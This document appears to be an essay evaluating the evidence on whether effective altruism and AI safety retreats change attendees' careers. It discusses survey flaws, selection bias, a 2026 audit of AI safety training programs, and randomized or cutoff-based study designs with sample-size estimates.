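The Czech organizers set aside half an hour on Sunday for their feedback form because they doubted that people would complete such a long one at home. Attendees planned to spend two more hours a week on EA, an increase of 17 percent. The organizers thought the increase would matter only if some of it lasted, and planned to survey everyone again six months later. They had already seen a few attendees join existing projects, including preparations for an AI safety conference in Prague, and the groups in Brno and Bratislava become more active. One attendee wrote that they had thought of themselves as just an observer and were now determined to get quite involved.

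Before the 2022 Midwest retreat, its organizers decided to measure whether it helped with careers by asking newer members, before and after the weekend, how likely they were to pursue a high-impact career. Beforehand, 15 of 21 people (71 percent) put the likelihood at 60 percent or more. Afterward, 4 of 7 (57 percent) did. The decline means very little, because the share would have stayed at 71 percent if one more of the seven had answered 60 percent or more.

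The column headings in the source table list 30 respondents before the retreat and 15 after it, but the answers to this question add up to 21 and 7. Most likely, 30 and 15 people returned the two surveys, including guests, and the organizers counted only the newer members' answers here. This fits their plan to invite about 20 newer members. It is unclear how many people the averages for favors and connection are based on.

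The organizers described the changes in career likelihood as minor fluctuations and warned readers to take all the results with "a big grain of salt". Yet they concluded that attendees had made meaningful changes to their career plans, which the answers to their career question don't support. They may have based this conclusion on conversations. They were about 75 percent confident that attendees would be more engaged in the following semesters than if they had stayed home, but admitted that they had collected poor data on this.

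At the 2026 Midwest retreat, 36 people gave an average rating of 9.44 out of 10 for how likely they were to recommend it. The Net Promoter Score of 86 means that at least 31 of them gave a 9 or 10. If the organizers sent the form to all 49 people there, 13 did not answer. If those 13 had all given a 7 or 8, the score would have been 63, and if they had all given 6 or less, it would have been 37. Even then, most people there would have given the retreat a 9 or 10. But the organizers did not report whether anyone's career plans had changed.

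### New friends and new careers

These surveys are good evidence that people enjoyed themselves and met others. Showing that they met others doesn't require a comparison group, because someone who spends a weekend in a house with 24 people will almost certainly get to know more of them. Farestvedt also concluded that most of the value of the retreats funded by the Centre for Effective Altruism was social, especially the deeper connections people made.

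Careers are harder to study because the people who sign up for retreats are already unusual. Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) measured this at the 2023 EAGx conference in Australia. Before the conference, attendees had been to an average of 5.7 EA events in the past six months, compared with 3.1 for people on the organizers' mailing list and in similar circles who did not go. Attendees also had an average of 12.9 friends in EA whom they could ask for a favor, compared with 4.9 for those who did not go. A survey conducted only afterward would have made it look as though the conference had caused these differences.

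The four-day retreat that replaced an introductory course shows how easily this could happen with students. Soon afterward, two students joined a more advanced course, one was about to go on another retreat, and another had come to the group's events. That is at least four of the eight, while the organizer estimated that only 2 to 10 percent of people who start an ordinary introductory course stay involved. But the organizer had personally invited students who seemed thoughtful and excited about EA, and noted that this selection made the comparison confusing.

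Before-and-after surveys partly solve this problem by comparing people with their earlier selves, but only if the same people answer both times. At the 2022 Midwest retreat, two positive COVID tests disrupted Sunday, and only half as many people returned the second survey as the first. Suppose the figures for favors come from the same 21 and 7 people as the career question. If the 7 who answered again already knew 10 people each and the other 14 knew 4.6, the average beforehand would still be 6.4. The 7 would then have gained 2.5 people each, rather than 6.1, the difference between the two averages. The organizers could have avoided this uncertainty by reporting each person's change.

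The timing of a survey may also affect the answers. People who fill in a form at the end of a retreat are probably still elated, tired or both. They may sincerely expect to spend more time on EA, but they haven't yet returned to their coursework.

Even an honest answer months later wouldn't show what the person would have done without the retreat. After the 2022 Midwest retreat, all 15 respondents said it was at least as valuable as the alternative use of their time, and 11 said it was at least three times as valuable. They could compare it with an ordinary weekend, but they couldn't know how their next two years would have gone if they had stayed on campus. Some would have taken another course, met an adviser, or read something that had the same effect.

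Chance matters too when groups are small. If 5 percent of the students who apply for retreats would change their career plans in the next year anyway, a retreat for 15 of them that has no effect will still include at least two who change their plans about one time in six. Its organizers would then have at least two true and moving stories to tell, while the organizers of a retreat that did help might have none.

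### What people report months later

No organizer of the student retreats described here has published a survey taken six months or more afterward. The fullest later survey comes from a retreat that no student group ran. *AI Safety Europe Retreat 2023 Retrospective* (Wache, 2023) describes this three-day event in Berlin for 67 people, about half of them students. All the attendees already worked on AI safety or intended to.

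Four months later, 36 people (54 percent) replied to a question about how the retreat had affected them. Seven said it had influenced which area they chose to work in, and one had quit a job to move into AI safety. Seven had started research collaborations with people they met there. Five had applied because of the retreat to SERI MATS, a research training program, which accepted two of them for its in-person part. Three said not much had changed for them personally. The organizers didn't count projects or applications that people said would have happened without the retreat.

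These answers are some evidence against the worry about elation. At the end of the retreat, nine people had said they wanted to start a project because of it. The organizer who analyzed the survey expected about five to follow through, but more than nine people had started one. Intentions formed at the end of a retreat can evidently last, at least among people who have already chosen the field. Outright career changes were still rare, with one respondent (3 percent) having quit a job. Nobody tracked people who had wanted to go to Berlin but couldn't, so the survey relied on respondents' own judgment of what the retreat had caused.

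Base's survey of seven other retreats, taken three to eight months afterward, gives a rough upper limit on such changes. Base's scale for scoring attendees' written accounts gave 20 points for an internship, job or full-time grant at an EA-aligned organization. The retreats averaged about 1.4 points per attendee, before Base's adjustment for retreats that would have happened without the Centre's money. If all these points had come from such positions, about 7 percent of attendees would have gotten one because of a retreat. The true share must be lower, because attendees also received points for lesser things. Most of these attendees already ran EA groups, so the figure for ordinary students could be different.

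Base also found that a few people accounted for much of the value. At each event, including conferences, the three best stories supplied between 20 and 55 percent of the points. Farestvedt, who looked closely at 12 student and local retreats, warned that the value might be more concentrated than the interviews and feedback forms suggested. If so, an average can hide the few people who benefited most, and a survey that misses one of them can greatly underestimate a retreat's value.

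The Australian conference study is the closest thing to a controlled test of a weekend event in the movement. Fodor and Tidmarsh surveyed attendees before the conference and six months later, asked non-attendees the same questions over about the same period, and compared how much each group had changed. Across 20 measures of attitudes and behavior, including volunteering and applying for EA jobs, only the change in donations differed significantly between the groups. Fodor and Tidmarsh thought this difference was probably spurious, since a few people who donate once a year accounted for most of it.

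The number of people attendees could ask for a favor didn't rise significantly more than it did for non-attendees. This is surprising because the same measure nearly doubled at the Midwest retreat, and Base's respondents reported about as many new connections months later as they had at first. But Base asked how many connections people had made at the event, whereas Fodor and Tidmarsh asked how many people they knew well enough to ask for a favor. Someone could remember seven new acquaintances from a conference but have lost touch with seven other people, leaving the total unchanged.

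The study may also have been too small to detect a real change, since only 78 people finished it. One reader calculated that it had a 23 percent chance of detecting differences of about the size observed on the attitude and behavior scales, and that a good test would need around 200 people in each group. And a conference may affect people differently from a weekend in a shared house. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that all the gains people report on the last day of a retreat will last six months.

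Another reader said they had already been donating half of their income and helping to run a local group when, partly through discussions with other effective altruists, they left a job chosen for its salary and went to work on biosecurity. They thought they now did much more good. Most of the questions would not have captured this change, because by most measures of involvement the reader was already fully engaged. A test of how retreats affect careers therefore has to include questions about careers.

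### An audit of longer programs

AI safety organizations with far more money than student groups have the same gap in their evidence. In 2026 an evaluation specialist audited 17 programs that train people for careers in the field. None had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had announced, before a group of participants started, how it would measure success.

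Most of these programs are research fellowships and courses that last for weeks or months, so their results are weak evidence about weekend retreats. One exception is the Global Challenges Project, whose workshops last only a few days. At MATS, as SERI MATS is now called, 30 percent of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. The auditor suspected that people this motivated would often have entered the field without the program. That is probably also true of many students who give up a weekend to talk about AI safety.

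The auditor also pointed out that a student who gets a job because of a retreat adds a worker to the field only if the employer wouldn't otherwise have hired someone equally good. Surveys of attendees can't settle this, though it might help to ask the employer who else was on the shortlist. A representative of MATS replied that its main aim is to get talented people into the field sooner, whether or not they would have arrived eventually. Student organizers could make the same argument, but they would then need to measure how much sooner attendees enter the field because of a retreat.

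### Randomizing admission

A commenter on *Against (most) community retreats (FBB #12)* proposed admitting suitable applicants at random and combining the results of several retreats. This would give a fairer comparison, because people who got a place and people who didn't would be alike on average. Any large difference between them later would probably be due to the retreat.

The sample size for such a test depends on the share of people who would change their plans without a retreat, which nobody knows. If that share is 5 percent and a retreat raises it to 15 percent, researchers would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. With 15 attendees at each retreat, that means 10 retreats. If a retreat raises the share only to 10 percent, they would need about 435 people in each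 group and 29 retreats.

Levin guesses that 5 to 10 percent of attendees make a major shift, which fits the harder case better and could even be consistent with no effect. If 10 percent of attendees change their plans and 5 percent would have done so anyway, the retreat caused only half of the changes.

These numbers also hold only if everyone who gets a place attends and answers the later survey. In the Australian study, 42 percent of people dropped out between the two surveys. At Harvard's spring 2022 retreat, 50 people registered and about 32 came. To keep the groups comparable, researchers have to include people who got a place but stayed home in the same group as those who went, which makes the measured effect smaller.

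| Share who change plans with a retreat (5 percent without one) | People in each group | Retreats for 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 140 | 10 |
| 15 percent, if 42 percent don't answer the survey | 242 | 17 |
| 15 percent, if 36 percent of those given a place don't come | about 290 | 13 |
| 10 percent | 435 | 29 |

Ten retreats is realistic, since Farestvedt assessed 12 Centre-funded retreats in depth. Finding enough applicants would be harder, because each retreat would need about 30 suitable people for 15 places, and many student groups struggle to fill the places they have. A regional retreat might find them more easily. Bass Lake drew about twice as many people as its organizers expected, though they would have had to turn away about half of the students who came.

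Students who go on a retreat may tell rejected friends on their campus about an internship or bring them to a meeting. The rejected students would then also benefit from the retreat, and researchers would underestimate its effect. Attendees also influence one another, so 15 people at one retreat provide less information than 15 who never met, and the true numbers would be somewhat higher than those in the table.

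Rejection could bias the result in the other direction. One reader of the Australian study, who had attended the conference, warned that people turned away from EA events have felt unimportant and gradually stopped taking part. If a random rejection discourages a student from applying for anything else, the retreat will look more effective than it is. Organizers could make rejection less discouraging by announcing the lottery in advance. They could also promise everyone a place and randomly assign each student to the fall or spring retreat. This would be kinder, but researchers could compare the two groups for only one semester, which is probably too short to see many career changes.

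A test need not cost much, because the retreats would take place anyway. Fodor and Tidmarsh spent about 100 hours and 4,000 Australian dollars on their study, including a 50-dollar donation to a charity of each respondent's choice. A test with 280 people would cost more, and a student group could not run a useful one alone, but the Centre could pay for one test for all its groups.

### Comparing people who narrowly missed a place

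An easier method, called a regression discontinuity design, is to compare applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed out. If organizers score each applicant, those just above and just below the cutoff are probably much alike, and places don't have to be assigned by lottery. The auditor recommended this method for the 17 training programs because they already have years of scores and contact details, and anyone can look up former applicants' jobs online. The auditor proposed measuring whether a person worked full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admissions decision. First-year students would still be in college by then, so a student group might count research placements and relevant internships instead.

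The difficulty for student retreats is again a lack of people. Many groups accept nearly everyone and don't score applicants. Even a selective retreat might have only four applicants just above the cutoff and four just below it, so it would take 35 retreats to collect 140 people on each side. Including applicants further from the cutoff would enlarge the sample, but the rejected applicants would then be weaker on average, which would make the retreat look more effective than it was.

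This method also measures the effect only on borderline applicants. Someone who helps run AI safety training courses objected that a course for 15 people exists mostly for the best three, whom a study of applicants near the cutoff would leave out. The auditor answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points are plausible, and comparing applicants near the cutoff can't settle the disagreement, but it could help organizers decide whether to admit 20 people or 15.

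Fodor and Tidmarsh suggested combining the two methods at large conferences by drawing lots among about 60 borderline applicants. This avoids turning away the strongest applicants. But with 30 people in each group, researchers would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 15 percent, so they would need to repeat the lottery at several events.

Students who accept a place and then don't come are another possible comparison group, and almost every retreat has some. Those who fell ill the day before are probably much like those who went, but those who lost interest or had too much coursework are not, so organizers would have to record why each person dropped out. They would also need to ask on the application form for permission to contact applicants a year or two later.
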